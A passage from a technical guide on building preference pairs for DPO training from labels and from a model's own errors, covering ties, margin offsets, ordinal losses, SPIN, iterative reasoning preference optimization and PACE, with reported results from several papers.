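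The drawback is that the true label is never paired with the labels next to it. No pair trains the model to prefer "mild" to "moderate", which is probably the hardest distinction for it to learn. A developer could keep all four pairs that contain the true label and apply the minimum gap only to the others, which gives six pairs in total.

Adjacent pairs, by contrast, train every fine distinction but include both pairs that the one-level labeling error reverses. The first training step also lowers levels 4 and 5 equally, because level 5 loses one comparison while level 4 loses two and wins one. The difference between the extremes appears only with further training.

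Pairing the top answer with the bottom one is common when a model has scored several free-text answers. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, contrast this with OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early chat-style model whose developers turned each human ranking into all possible pairs. They propose training without pairs. One of their losses compares the best answer with all the others at once, as S-DPO does, then the second-best with those that remain, and so on. They report that this kind of training beat pairwise methods on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To use it on the severity scale, a developer would first have to decide how to handle the tie.

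The protein work gives little reason to worry about which pairing rule to use. According to Ferragu and colleagues, earlier researchers who sampled pairs at fixed distances in the ranking found that most distances worked about as well as random pairing. Ferragu and colleagues paired only variants with mutations in similar places. Their models performed about as well as models trained with standard DPO, so many of the possible pairs were evidently redundant. Training also converged 1.7 to 5.4 times faster, although part of that speed came from a more efficient way of computing probabilities.

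*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested ties more directly. It had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the translations automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse and kept the model closer to the reference model. This fits the theory that when neither answer is better, the ideal margin is zero, so the pair keeps the ratio of the two probabilities where the reference model had it.

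They also tried two losses that give ties their own probability, and could then add tied pairs without the drop in quality. On the severity scale, such a loss would preserve whatever preference the reference model had between "none" and "moderate", and preserving it has no obvious value. Dropping tied pairs is simpler. The program should not break ties by position in the file, because it would then always prefer 1 over 3 and train the model to underrate severity.

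### How large the margin should be

Ordinary DPO treats "2 over 5" and "2 over 3" alike, although the first mistake is much larger. One remedy is to subtract a number m from the margin, so that the model has to separate some pairs further than others:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta \cdot \text{margin} - m)$$

Papers often call m a margin too, but "offset" avoids confusion with the quantity it is subtracted from. With m = 0, this is the DPO loss. A positive offset raises the pair's starting weight from 0.50 to σ(m), which is 0.73 for m = 1 and 0.95 for m = 3. The weight falls to 0.50 only when β · margin reaches m.

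The labels give only an order, so they don't determine how large the offset m should be for each pair. The obvious choice is to set m equal to the distance gap. With β at 0.5, the weight for a gap of one then falls to one half at a margin of 2, where training has shifted the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of about 7. For a gap of three, the margin is 6 and the factor is about 400. Offsets of 1, 4 and 9 for gaps of one, two and three would fit the order equally well, as would 1, 1.1 and 1.2. The order shows that the pair "2 over 5" should be stronger than "2 over 4", since 4 lies between 2 and 5, but not whether "2 over 3" should be stronger than "4 over 5".

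Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, get round this by asking labelers which of two preference pairs has the stronger contrast. The model's current margin on the weaker pair, multiplied by β, then becomes the offset for the stronger one. In tests on chat answers scored by language models, this method ranked new pairs more accurately than using the score differences as offsets. But the quality of the generated text could fall when this gain came from ranking weak preferences better and strong ones worse.

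Ordinal regression, an older statistical method, learns the spacing from the data instead. For a severity grade it gives each case x a single score s(x) and places four thresholds on the same line, which divide it into five stretches, one per level. The probability that the grade is at most k is

$$P(\text{level} \le k \mid x) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s(x))$$

where ζ_k is the threshold between level k and level k + 1. If the cases called "moderate" vary widely, the two thresholds around that level can move apart. The developer doesn't have to specify any distances, or build any pairs.

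Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, apply this idea to graded comparisons, in which annotators say that one answer is slightly better, better or much better than another. The score s is now the difference between the two answers' rewards. For a preference of strength k, the probability is

$$P(\text{strength } k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_k - s)$$

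with the threshold above the strongest level set to infinity. Suppose the thresholds for the three strengths have settled at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the rewards differ by 2. The model then gives "better" a probability of σ(1) − σ(−0.5) = 0.35, and the loss for a pair with that label is −log 0.35 = 1.04.

Replacing the reward difference with β · margin gives the ordinal DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{ordinal DPO}} = -\log\big[\sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - \beta \cdot \text{margin}) - \sigma(\zeta_k - \beta \cdot \text{margin})\big]$$

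For the strongest level, the first term in the brackets is 1, so the loss reduces to −log σ(β · margin − ζ_k). This is the loss with an offset, except that the model learns the offset. In ordinary DPO a larger margin always lowers the loss, but the weaker levels here have an upper threshold as well as a lower one. With the thresholds above, a "slightly better" pair has a loss of 1.41 when β · margin is 1 and 2.24 when it is 3, so training would shrink the larger margin. Training also needs a penalty on the size of the thresholds. Without one, a model that already places every pair in the right stretch can keep lowering its loss by making all its rewards and thresholds larger.

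A program could use the distance gap as the strength k for label-derived pairs. The thresholds would then set the margin for a gap of two, although "2 over 4" and "3 over 5" would still count as equally strong. Afsharrad and colleagues give the DPO loss only as an extension and didn't train a model with it.

Their measured gains are for reward models. They compared their best version with three methods for using graded preferences that rely on hand-set numbers: offsets, loss weights, and soft probabilities in place of hard labels. They trained the models on graded comparisons from HelpSteer3 and the earlier HelpSteer2. The two tests measure how often the reward model ranks the better answer first. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

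| Data and base model | RewardBench, ordinal | RewardBench, best rival | RM-Bench, ordinal | RM-Bench, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 84.3 | 80.2 | 65.1 | 65.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9 | 80.0 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 80.7 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.7 | 80.5 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9 | 75.6 | 60.1 | 62.0 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 76.4 | 73.0 | 61.5 | 60.9 |

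The ordinal model beat the best of its three rivals in seven of twelve comparisons. That is a hard standard, since each rival was the best in some of the comparisons. Averaged over the six RewardBench results, the ordinal model scored 78.5, against 76.8 for the strongest single rival. The gain looks real but modest, and a developer willing to try several hand-set methods could often match it.

The ordinal model was clearly better at predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 test pairs with seven possible grades, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best rival scored 16.1% and 48.7%, even after Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to its finished rewards. (The paper's more prominent figure of about 85% within one grade comes from other data.) When they shifted every training label by one grade, the RewardBench score hardly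 changed, so learned thresholds may work well even when graders are consistently too strict or too lenient.

### Distractors ranked by students

The order can also come from what people do. In *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2025) wanted a model that writes tempting wrong answers, or distractors, for computer science exams. They had 541 questions on Python, databases and machine learning from a South Korean learning platform, and used 444 for training. Hundreds of students had answered each question, and the platform recorded how often they picked each distractor. A distractor that 20% of students choose ranks above one that 3% choose. The preferred answer in each pair is therefore a wrong answer, because a good distractor misleads students.

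The questions had only about three distractors each, so the researchers needed more, and a way to rank the new ones. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model as a ranker. It reads a question, the right answer and two distractors, explains why a student might fall for each, and names the more tempting one. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for SFT after being told which distractor students had picked more often. The researchers then ran the trained ranker on its training questions. Where it named the wrong distractor, they used its output as the rejected answer and GPT-4o's explanation as the chosen one.

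| Ranker | Python | Databases | Machine learning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, same reasoning format | 0.686 | 0.664 | 0.570 | 0.640 |
| After SFT | 0.642 | 0.650 | 0.677 | 0.657 |
| After SFT and DPO | 0.712 | 0.659 | 0.655 | 0.675 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The average gain from DPO was small and came almost entirely from Python, while accuracy on machine learning fell. The test had only 97 questions, 13 of them on databases, so a difference of 1.8 points could easily be chance. The task is also hard for people, as two professors of data science judged 60 pairs and got 71.7% right, against 70% for the ranker, a difference of about one pair.

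GPT-4o then wrote three new distractors per question, and the ranker placed them among the originals without changing the students' ordering of those originals. On average, 1.45 of the top three distractors were new. The researchers paired each of the top n distractors with each of the bottom n, which gives nine pairs for six distractors and n = 3. This produced 7,613 sets of chosen and rejected distractors for training the generator. They also tried dividing the ranking into consecutive groups and pairing distractors across all the groups. They describe the results as inferior in the main text but report no significant difference in the appendix.

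These pairs are only partly derived from labels. Student choices determine the order when both distractors are original, but the ranker orders every pair that includes a new one, and it is wrong about a third of the time on the test questions. The new distractors still seem to have helped. When Lee and colleagues trained on the original distractors alone, DPO was no better than SFT, but it was better with the larger set. Against GPT-4o's distractors for Python, the SFT model won 158 comparisons and lost 199, while the DPO model won 184 and lost 156. The ranker that had helped to order the training data also judged these comparisons, which favours a model trained on its rankings.

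The test with students doesn't have that problem. Fifteen college students answered 40 questions, each with one distractor from each of four models.

| Source of distractor | Times students picked it | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 0.119 |
| SFT model | 74 | 0.194 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82 | 0.162 |
| DPO model | 86 | 0.212 |

The discrimination index measures how much more often strong students avoid a distractor than weak ones do. The DPO model came first on both measures, but it led GPT-3.5 by only four picks. The index compares the top and bottom 27% of fifteen students, about four people in each group. These results are consistent with ranked pairs helping, but they are far too few to establish it.

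DPO made the distractors more tempting but less reliable. On machine learning questions, the share that were valid wrong options fell from 80% after SFT to 71% after DPO. Ranking options by how well they attract students naturally carries this risk, because a correct option is the surest to attract them.

### Preferring the less wrong answer

A model can train on wrong answers alone if they can be ranked by how wrong they are. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four tasks where wrongness could be measured. In one, the model looked for the shortest path through a network. If the shortest path had length 5, an answer of 8 was less wrong than an answer of 11. In another, the model filled three blanks under factual constraints and was scored by the number of correct blanks. The other two tasks were multiple-choice commonsense questions, where a separate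 model scored each option's plausibility, and short biographies, scored by the share of their facts that Wikipedia supports.

The researchers sampled ten answers per question from each of three language models, discarded the correct ones, and paired the rest so that the less wrong answer was the chosen one. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 4,000 pairs. In most of their experiments GPT-4o ranked the answers, because they were interested in tasks without a known answer. They also ran a version that ranked answers directly by the measures of wrongness, which corresponds to label-derived pairs.

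The table compares that version with pairs that rank a right answer above a wrong one, and with an equal mixture of the two. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Task | Measure | Before DPO | Wrong over wrong | Right over wrong | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill three blanks | Accuracy | 55.5% | 58.1% | 78.7% | 74.0% |
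| | Calibration error | 0.235 | 0.185 | 0.110 | 0.025 |
| Commonsense | Accuracy | 66.9% | 69.7% | 71.1% | 74.8% |
| | Calibration error | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.183 | 0.113 |
| Shortest path | Accuracy | 14.2% | 22.6% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| | Calibration error | 0.649 | 0.474 | 0.537 | 0.490 |

Training on wrong answers alone raised accuracy on all three tasks, and on biographies from 2.7% to 8.6%. Pairs with a right answer on the chosen side raised it more, by an average of 13 points against 5 on the tasks in the table. Replacing half of the right-over-wrong pairs with wrong-over-wrong ones barely reduced accuracy on average and improved calibration on every task. This is probably the best argument for keeping the five extra pairs on the severity scale, but it comes from small tests, with about 60 questions for two of these tasks and 38 for commonsense.

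Oddly, a more accurate order didn't bring larger gains in accuracy. On the shortest-path task, pairs ranked by GPT-4o raised accuracy to 30.3%, compared with 22.6% for pairs ranked by true path length. The GPT-4o version kept only the tenth of pairs with the largest score gaps, while the version based on path length accepted any difference. The minimum gap may therefore explain the result better than any virtue of the judge. (How much a quality gap is worth when both answers are weak is a question of its own.)

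### Answers that have no place on the scale

A distance rule needs every possible answer to have a position on the scale. If the model can also reply that a case report doesn't contain enough information to grade the severity, that reply has no position, so the rule can't measure its distance from "mild". It is the best answer when the report really lacks the information, but otherwise it may be worse than a slightly wrong grade.

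Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, deal with this by making the order depend on the prompt. They gave four models 100 questions on criminal law, each with six different sets of retrieved passages, three of which contained the passage with the answer. When that passage was missing, a response that declined to answer beat any attempt, and no other label counted. When it was present, a program compared two responses on four labels in turn: whether the model attempted an answer, whether the passages supported it, whether it was correct, and whether it was complete. The first label on which the responses differed decided the preference. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 gave a preference, and the researchers dropped the rest as ties. A language model supplied the labels, but the same rule would work with human ones.

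Neutral options cause a subtler problem because the middle of an agreement scale can express either a moderate view or no view at all. The graded comparisons that Afsharrad and colleagues used have the same ambiguity, because an annotator gives the middle grade both when two answers seem equally good and when unsure which is better. A program that counts steps along the scale will treat "no opinion" as almost correct when the label is "slightly agree". Leaving neutral answers out of the pairs is safer unless the dataset records the two meanings separately.

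In opinion surveys, the ground truth is also a problem, because no answer is correct. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, train models on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about politics, religion and social norms. One question asks how often journalists cover elections fairly, from 1 (very often) to 4 (not at all often). To get one label, the researchers combine the responses of a group, using the mean, the median or the most common answer.

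The most common answer, the median and the mean can differ widely when a population is divided. If 42% of people answer 1, 9% answer 2, 4% answer 3 and 45% answer 4, the most common answer is 4, the median is 2, and the mean is 2.52, which rounds to 3. A program that treats the median as correct and ranks the other options by their distance from it would prefer answer 3, which 4% of people gave, to answer 4, which 45% gave. Qi and colleagues train the model to predict the combined label as an ordinary classification task, without building pairs, and report that the method of combining answers made a large difference to the results.

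## Making pairs from a model's own errors

The wrong answers in the earlier pairs mostly came from outside the model: from an examiner, a grading scale, or a program that edits the right answer. The model might never have given them. A developer can instead let the model answer each question and reject the mistakes it makes. This takes a ground truth for every question but no list of wrong options. The procedure is a loop:

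1. Fine-tune a model on the dataset's answers with SFT.
2. Sample several answers to each question from the model.
3. Check each sample against the ground truth and sort the samples into right and wrong.
4. Build pairs with a wrong sample as the rejected answer. The chosen answer is either the ground truth or a right sample.
5. Train on the pairs with DPO, with the current model as the reference model.
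6. Go back to step 2 with the newly trained model.

Suppose the model answers the earlier quadratic equation, (x + 2)(x − 7) = 0, eight times without seeing any options. It gives −2 and 7 five times, 2 and −7 twice, and only 7 once. The three wrong samples become rejected answers, and two of them contain the sign error because the model makes that mistake more often. The incomplete answer "x = 7" wasn't among the original distractors, so no exam-based pair would have contained it. After a round of training, the model might answer correctly seven times out of eight, and the next pairs would contain only the remaining mistake. Parikh and colleagues used this kind of loop.

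Two methods from 2024 differ in where the chosen answer comes from. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) always takes it from the dataset and skips the check in step 3. Iterative reasoning preference optimization samples both answers in the pair from the model and uses the label only to sort them into chosen and rejected. The models in both studies are long out of date, but later researchers have kept building on the methods.

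### Rejecting every sample

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, started from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had already gone through SFT on about 200,000 dialogues. They took 50,000 prompts from the same dialogues, sampled one answer to each from the model, and rejected it in favour of the dataset's answer. Later rounds added the previous round's pairs to the new ones. The loss for one pair is

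$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid q)}{\pi_t(y_c \mid q)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid q)}{\pi_t(y' \mid q)}\right]\right)$$

where π_t is the model at the start of the round and y′ is its sample. This is the DPO loss with λ in place of β and a new reference model in every round. The name comes from a comparison with games: the new model learns to tell the dataset's answers from those of its earlier self, which then gives way to a stronger opponent.

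Chen and colleagues proved that, if the model is flexible enough and λ is suitable, this process stops changing the model only when the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the dataset. At that point, when any two answers are paired, either is equally likely to be the preferred one, so the updates cancel on average.

The table gives the average over six standard tests, and separately the scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

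| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 |

More SFT on the same dialogues lowered the average score, while SPIN raised it and overtook the DPO model after two rounds. The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset limits how much the model can improve. OpenAI's models generated the dialogues, although Chen and colleagues call the answers human, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model.

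The model seems to have learned to add a disclaimer more reliably than to leave out doubtful figures. Asked how people commute in Southampton, the original model gave exact percentages, which were probably invented. The dataset's answer begins with a disclaimer about the lack of current data, and after training the model began the same way and left out the percentages. But when asked about the economy of Horsham, the model after three rounds gave the disclaimer and then a growth forecast of 2.3% a year, which it attributed to the accounting firm PwC.

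SPIN doesn't check whether the model's samples are correct, so it also rejects correct ones. If the dataset's answer is "x = −2, x = 7", SPIN treats "x = 7, x = −2" as a mistake. *FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) describes the same problem in spreadsheets, where SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 give the same result. If the dataset uses the short form for one question and the long form for another, SPIN can lower the probability of each form in turn.

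Xie addresses this by running every sampled formula. Samples that match the dataset exactly or fail to run are discarded, and those with a wrong result get full weight. Formulas that give the right result in another form get a weight of 0.25 times their share of the remaining samples. If they make up a fifth of those samples, each one has a weight of 0.05, which slightly favours the dataset's style without treating a correct formula as a serious mistake. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method raised the share of formulas with the right result by 6.0 points over SFT, to 87.1%, and exact matches by 6.7 points, to 74.9%.

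### Sampling both sides

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) wanted to train models to reason, but many reasoning datasets give only a final answer. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 20 or 30 solutions to each question and sorted them into right and wrong by their final answers. They then paired the solutions in order, one right with one wrong, returning to the start of a list when it ran out, until they had 10 to 20 pairs. With five right and three wrong solutions, for example, the fourth pair reuses the first wrong one. Questions with no right solutions or no wrong ones gave no pairs.

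Their loss adds a second term to DPO:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid q)}{|y_c|}$$

The added term is the SFT loss on the chosen solution, divided by the solution's length in tokens, |y_c|. Its weight, α, was 1 in all the experiments. The term is meant to keep the chosen solution from losing probability, which can happen under DPO alone.

The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K, on the harder competition problems of MATH, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles.

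| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO alone | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| Full method, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Full method, round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Full method, round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Full method, round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

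On the science questions, DPO alone produced more than half of the total gain. On both mathematics tests, it did worse than SFT, and only the combined loss beat SFT. The rejected solutions still mattered in mathematics, because SFT on the right solutions also raised the probability of the wrong ones by almost as much. This is presumably because right and wrong solutions from the same model share most of their wording.

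New samples also helped. A second round with new pairs raised the GSM8K score from 73.1% to 78.0%, while doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised it only to 74.8%. The later gains on ARC-Challenge are less certain, because the 1.9-point difference between the first and third rounds is about 22 of 1,172 questions.

Rejecting a whole solution can also lower the probability of its correct steps along with the faulty one. For example, a pupil's solution might correctly set both factors to zero and find x = 7, but then conclude from x + 2 = 0 that x = 2. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes an earlier remedy, Step-DPO, which keeps the correct opening fixed and compares only a right and a wrong version of the first faulty step. This requires a label for the step, which an answer key doesn't provide.

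It is unclear how much new ability such loops create. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that the model from the first round, given enough attempts, could solve nearly all the questions that models newly solved after repeated rounds of training on their own output. Later rounds therefore mainly made the model better at selecting answers it could already produce. This test is weak on multiple-choice questions, because enough blind guesses will eventually include the right option, but it is more convincing for mathematics and programming.

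### What the checker must do

A pair is only as reliable as the check that decided which of its two responses was correct. Exact string matching is the simplest check, but it isn't enough on its own for almost every kind of answer.

| Kind of answer | Ground truth | Also right | Wrong, but easy to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | A | (A) | "A or C" |
| Number | 0.5 | 1/2 | −0.5, if the checker drops the sign |
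| Several numbers | −2 and 7 | 7 and −2 | −2, 2 and 7, if it only looks for the two right values |
| Formula | SUM(A1:A5) | A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 | SUM(A1:A6), if cell A6 is empty |
| Free text | vitamin B1 | thiamine | vitamin B12, which contains the right string |

When answers are letters or numbers, the main task in checking them is finding the final answer in the model's output. Pang and colleagues told the model to reason first and then end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. For MATH, they also put four worked examples in the prompt so that the model would write answers in a form that a program could normalise and compare. A solution without the required ending would count as wrong even if its mathematics was right, so the model may learn more about formatting than about the subject from some early pairs.

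Free-text answers usually need a judge model, because no list of accepted phrases will be complete. Which answer in the pair is preferred then depends on the judge as well as the label.

If the checker is too strict, correct samples end up as rejected answers, whether the chosen answer is the ground truth or another sample. A checker that is too lenient does more harm when the chosen answer is a sample, because a wrong sample that it marks correct can then be chosen. If the chosen answer is always the ground truth, that wrong sample is just left out of the pairs.

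Even a perfect comparison of final answers accepts lucky guesses, although Pang and colleagues' method improved the ARC-Challenge score despite this noise. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts re-examined mathematics solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. They found that 28% were false positives when the model had needed one or two attempts to get a solution accepted, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two judge models found only about a quarter to half as many false positives as the experts did.

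The rise follows from simple probability. Let a be the chance that a sampled solution is truly right and ε the chance that a wrong one passes. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong is then

$$\frac{(1-a)\,\varepsilon}{a + (1-a)\,\varepsilon}$$

With ε at 5%, this share is about 5% for questions that the model truly solves half the time, but 49% for questions that it solves one time in twenty. Sampling more answers makes more hard questions usable, but the chosen answers for those questions are less trustworthy.

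### What breaks over successive rounds

A model yields fewer pairs as it improves. On the science questions, Pang and colleagues had about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. At 20 pairs per question, the last set may have covered as few as 250 of the 7,700 training questions. In the third round they raised the sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied, but still found no mistakes for many questions.

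The next table gives the chance that a set of independent samples contains both a right and a wrong answer.

| Chance that one sample is right | 2 samples | 8 samples | 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 18% | 57% | 96% |
| 99% | 2% | 8% | 26% |

The figures are the same for a question that the model gets right only 10% or 1% of the time, but the missing answer is then the chosen one. Using the ground truth as a chosen answer solves this problem, and Pang and colleagues did so for GSM8K by adding the dataset's written solutions to the model's right ones. There is no similar fix for questions that the model has mastered, though losing them does little harm if the mastery is real. Questions with a wrong label are more troublesome, because the model's correct answers to them are marked as mistakes and the questions never drop out.

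With SPIN, the number of pairs stays the same, but a growing share of them provide no training signal. When the model's sample is identical to the dataset's answer, the two terms in the loss cancel, so the loss is a constant 0.69 and its gradient is zero. If the model solves the quadratic equation 90% of the time and always writes the solutions in the dataset's order, nine out of ten SPIN pairs have zero gradient.

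In later tests, SPIN's scores could also fall. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *SPACE* that a Mistral model's average over ten tests peaked in the third of five rounds and then dropped. Its GSM8K score fell from 40.26 to 34.70, below the 37.68 it had before any training. They attribute the decline to the vanishing difference between the model's samples and the dataset's answers. That explains why the gains stop better than it explains why scores fall. Long chat answers are rarely identical, but Chen and colleagues proved that the average loss still has its minimum at the current model when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's.

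Overshooting may be part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues also derived where a round would end if training minimised the loss exactly:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid q) \propto \pi_t(y \mid q) \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid q)}{\pi_t(y \mid q)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here p_data is the probability of an answer in the dataset. Suppose the dataset uses one of two wordings 80% of the time and the model uses each half the time. With λ = 1, the model would use the common wording exactly 80% of the time after one round. With λ = 0.1, the value in Chen and colleagues' first three rounds, the odds for the common wording would become about a million to one. Real training moves toward those odds but stops long before reaching them. In the fourth round they raised λ to 5, for which the formula gives 57%, and the higher value may have helped that last round go smoothly.

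The original SPIN experiments had a further safeguard that the algorithm in the SPIN paper doesn't include. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the published SPIN code draws its rejected answers evenly from the two previous models. Alami and colleagues tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model and a variant of SPIN that also keeps the model near its starting point. With samples from two past models, the average score over six tests rose from 46.65 after the first round to 47.60 after the third. With samples from only the latest model, it barely changed, from 46.63 to 46.69.

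Checking the samples doesn't prevent a decline either. Rao and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO on checked pairs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using up to 16 samples per question. The model's average score on five mathematics tests fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. They blame the growing share of chosen answers with solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

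### Repairs

Wang and colleagues' replacement for the SPIN loss judges the two answers separately. For every answer, the model has to classify whether it came from the dataset or from the previous model. With one sample per dataset answer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid q)}{\pi_t(y_c \mid q)}\right) - \log \sigma\!\left(-\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid q)}{\pi_t(y' \mid q)}\right)$$

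If the two answers are identical, this loss is lowest, at 1.39, when the model gives that answer the same probability as before. Halving the probability raises the loss to 1.50, whereas the SPIN loss would stay at 0.69. Training on a pair of identical answers with this loss therefore keeps the answer's probability near its old value.

A largely overlapping team, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, kept the comparison but added a third answer, y₀, sampled from the model before the first round:

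$$L_{\text{triplet}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid q)}\right) - w \log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid q)}\right)$$

The model should prefer the dataset's answer to its current sample, and its current sample to its original sample. When the difference between the first two vanishes, the difference between the current and original samples can still guide training. The weight w was 0.1 after the first round, and α was 1. The loss has no reference model. Under SPIN, in nearly half the pairs, the dataset's answer had the higher reward but the model was still more likely to write the rejected answer.

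The table compares the two repairs with SPIN. Each repair starts from a different model and uses a different set of ten tests, so scores are comparable only within the Mistral columns or within the Zephyr columns.

| Round | SPIN, Mistral | SPACE, Mistral | SPIN, Zephyr | Triplet, Zephyr | Triplet without y₀, Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48.42 | 48.42 | 38.56 | 38.56 | 38.56 |
| 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
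| 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 39.84 | 42.56 | 39.45 |
| 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 41.14 | 42.79 | 41.63 |
| 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 40.92 | 43.23 | 41.64 |
| 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 40.62 | 43.47 | 41.79 |

Both repairs improved in every round and finished well above SPIN. The triplet method, using 50,000 dataset answers, also beat SFT on all 200,000, which scored 42.01. Most of its gain came from two of the ten tests. The score for following precise instructions rose from 2.76 to 31.08 and GSM8K from 25.85 to 40.67, while the other eight rose by only 0.7 points on average.

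The last column casts further doubt on the vanishing signal as the main cause of SPIN's decline. Without the third answer, the triplet loss has no other training signal when samples match the dataset, yet its score kept rising after the second round. Removing the reference model may explain much of the improvement. The third answer still added 1.7 points by the end, but it assumes, without checking, that newer samples are better than older ones. If the original model solved the equation and the current one makes a sign error, this part of the loss favours the error.

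When an answer key exists, Rao and colleagues' method, PACE, can build pairs even from questions on which every sample fails. PACE samples only two solutions per question. If one is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary pair, and if both are right, PACE discards the question. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model its own failed solution and the correct answer, and the model writes a correction. PACE then removes the final answer from the correction and checks whether the model can reach the correct answer from the remaining reasoning. If it can, the correction becomes the chosen response and the failed solution the rejected one.

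| Model | Before training | DPO, 2 samples | DPO, 16 samples | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 | 21.7 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

PACE roughly matched or beat 16-sample DPO while taking about a fifth to a quarter of the time. It beat two-sample DPO by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and repeated runs of either method typically varied by several tenths of a point. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary pairs built from the model's own errors.

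Rao and colleagues' explanation is that large numbers of samples do harm by finding lucky solutions, but one of their results is harder to reconcile with this. When they replaced a fifth of the labels with 0, searching through 16 samples found a match for the false label far more often than searching through two (28.1% against 4.3%). Yet two-sample DPO fell more, from 20.0% to 12.7% over four rounds, while 16-sample DPO went from 19.5% to 19.1% and PACE rose from 18.3% to 20.4%.

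Developers can also make the rounds much shorter. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares DPO on a fixed set of samples with versions that draw new samples during training, either continuously or at intervals. On tasks with checkable answers, both versions with new samples beat the fixed set by a wide margin. Continuous sampling also slightly outperformed GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method for verifiable rewards. It required updating the reference model during training, because the model's answers became much shorter when the reference model stayed fixed.

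## What the quality of each side contributes

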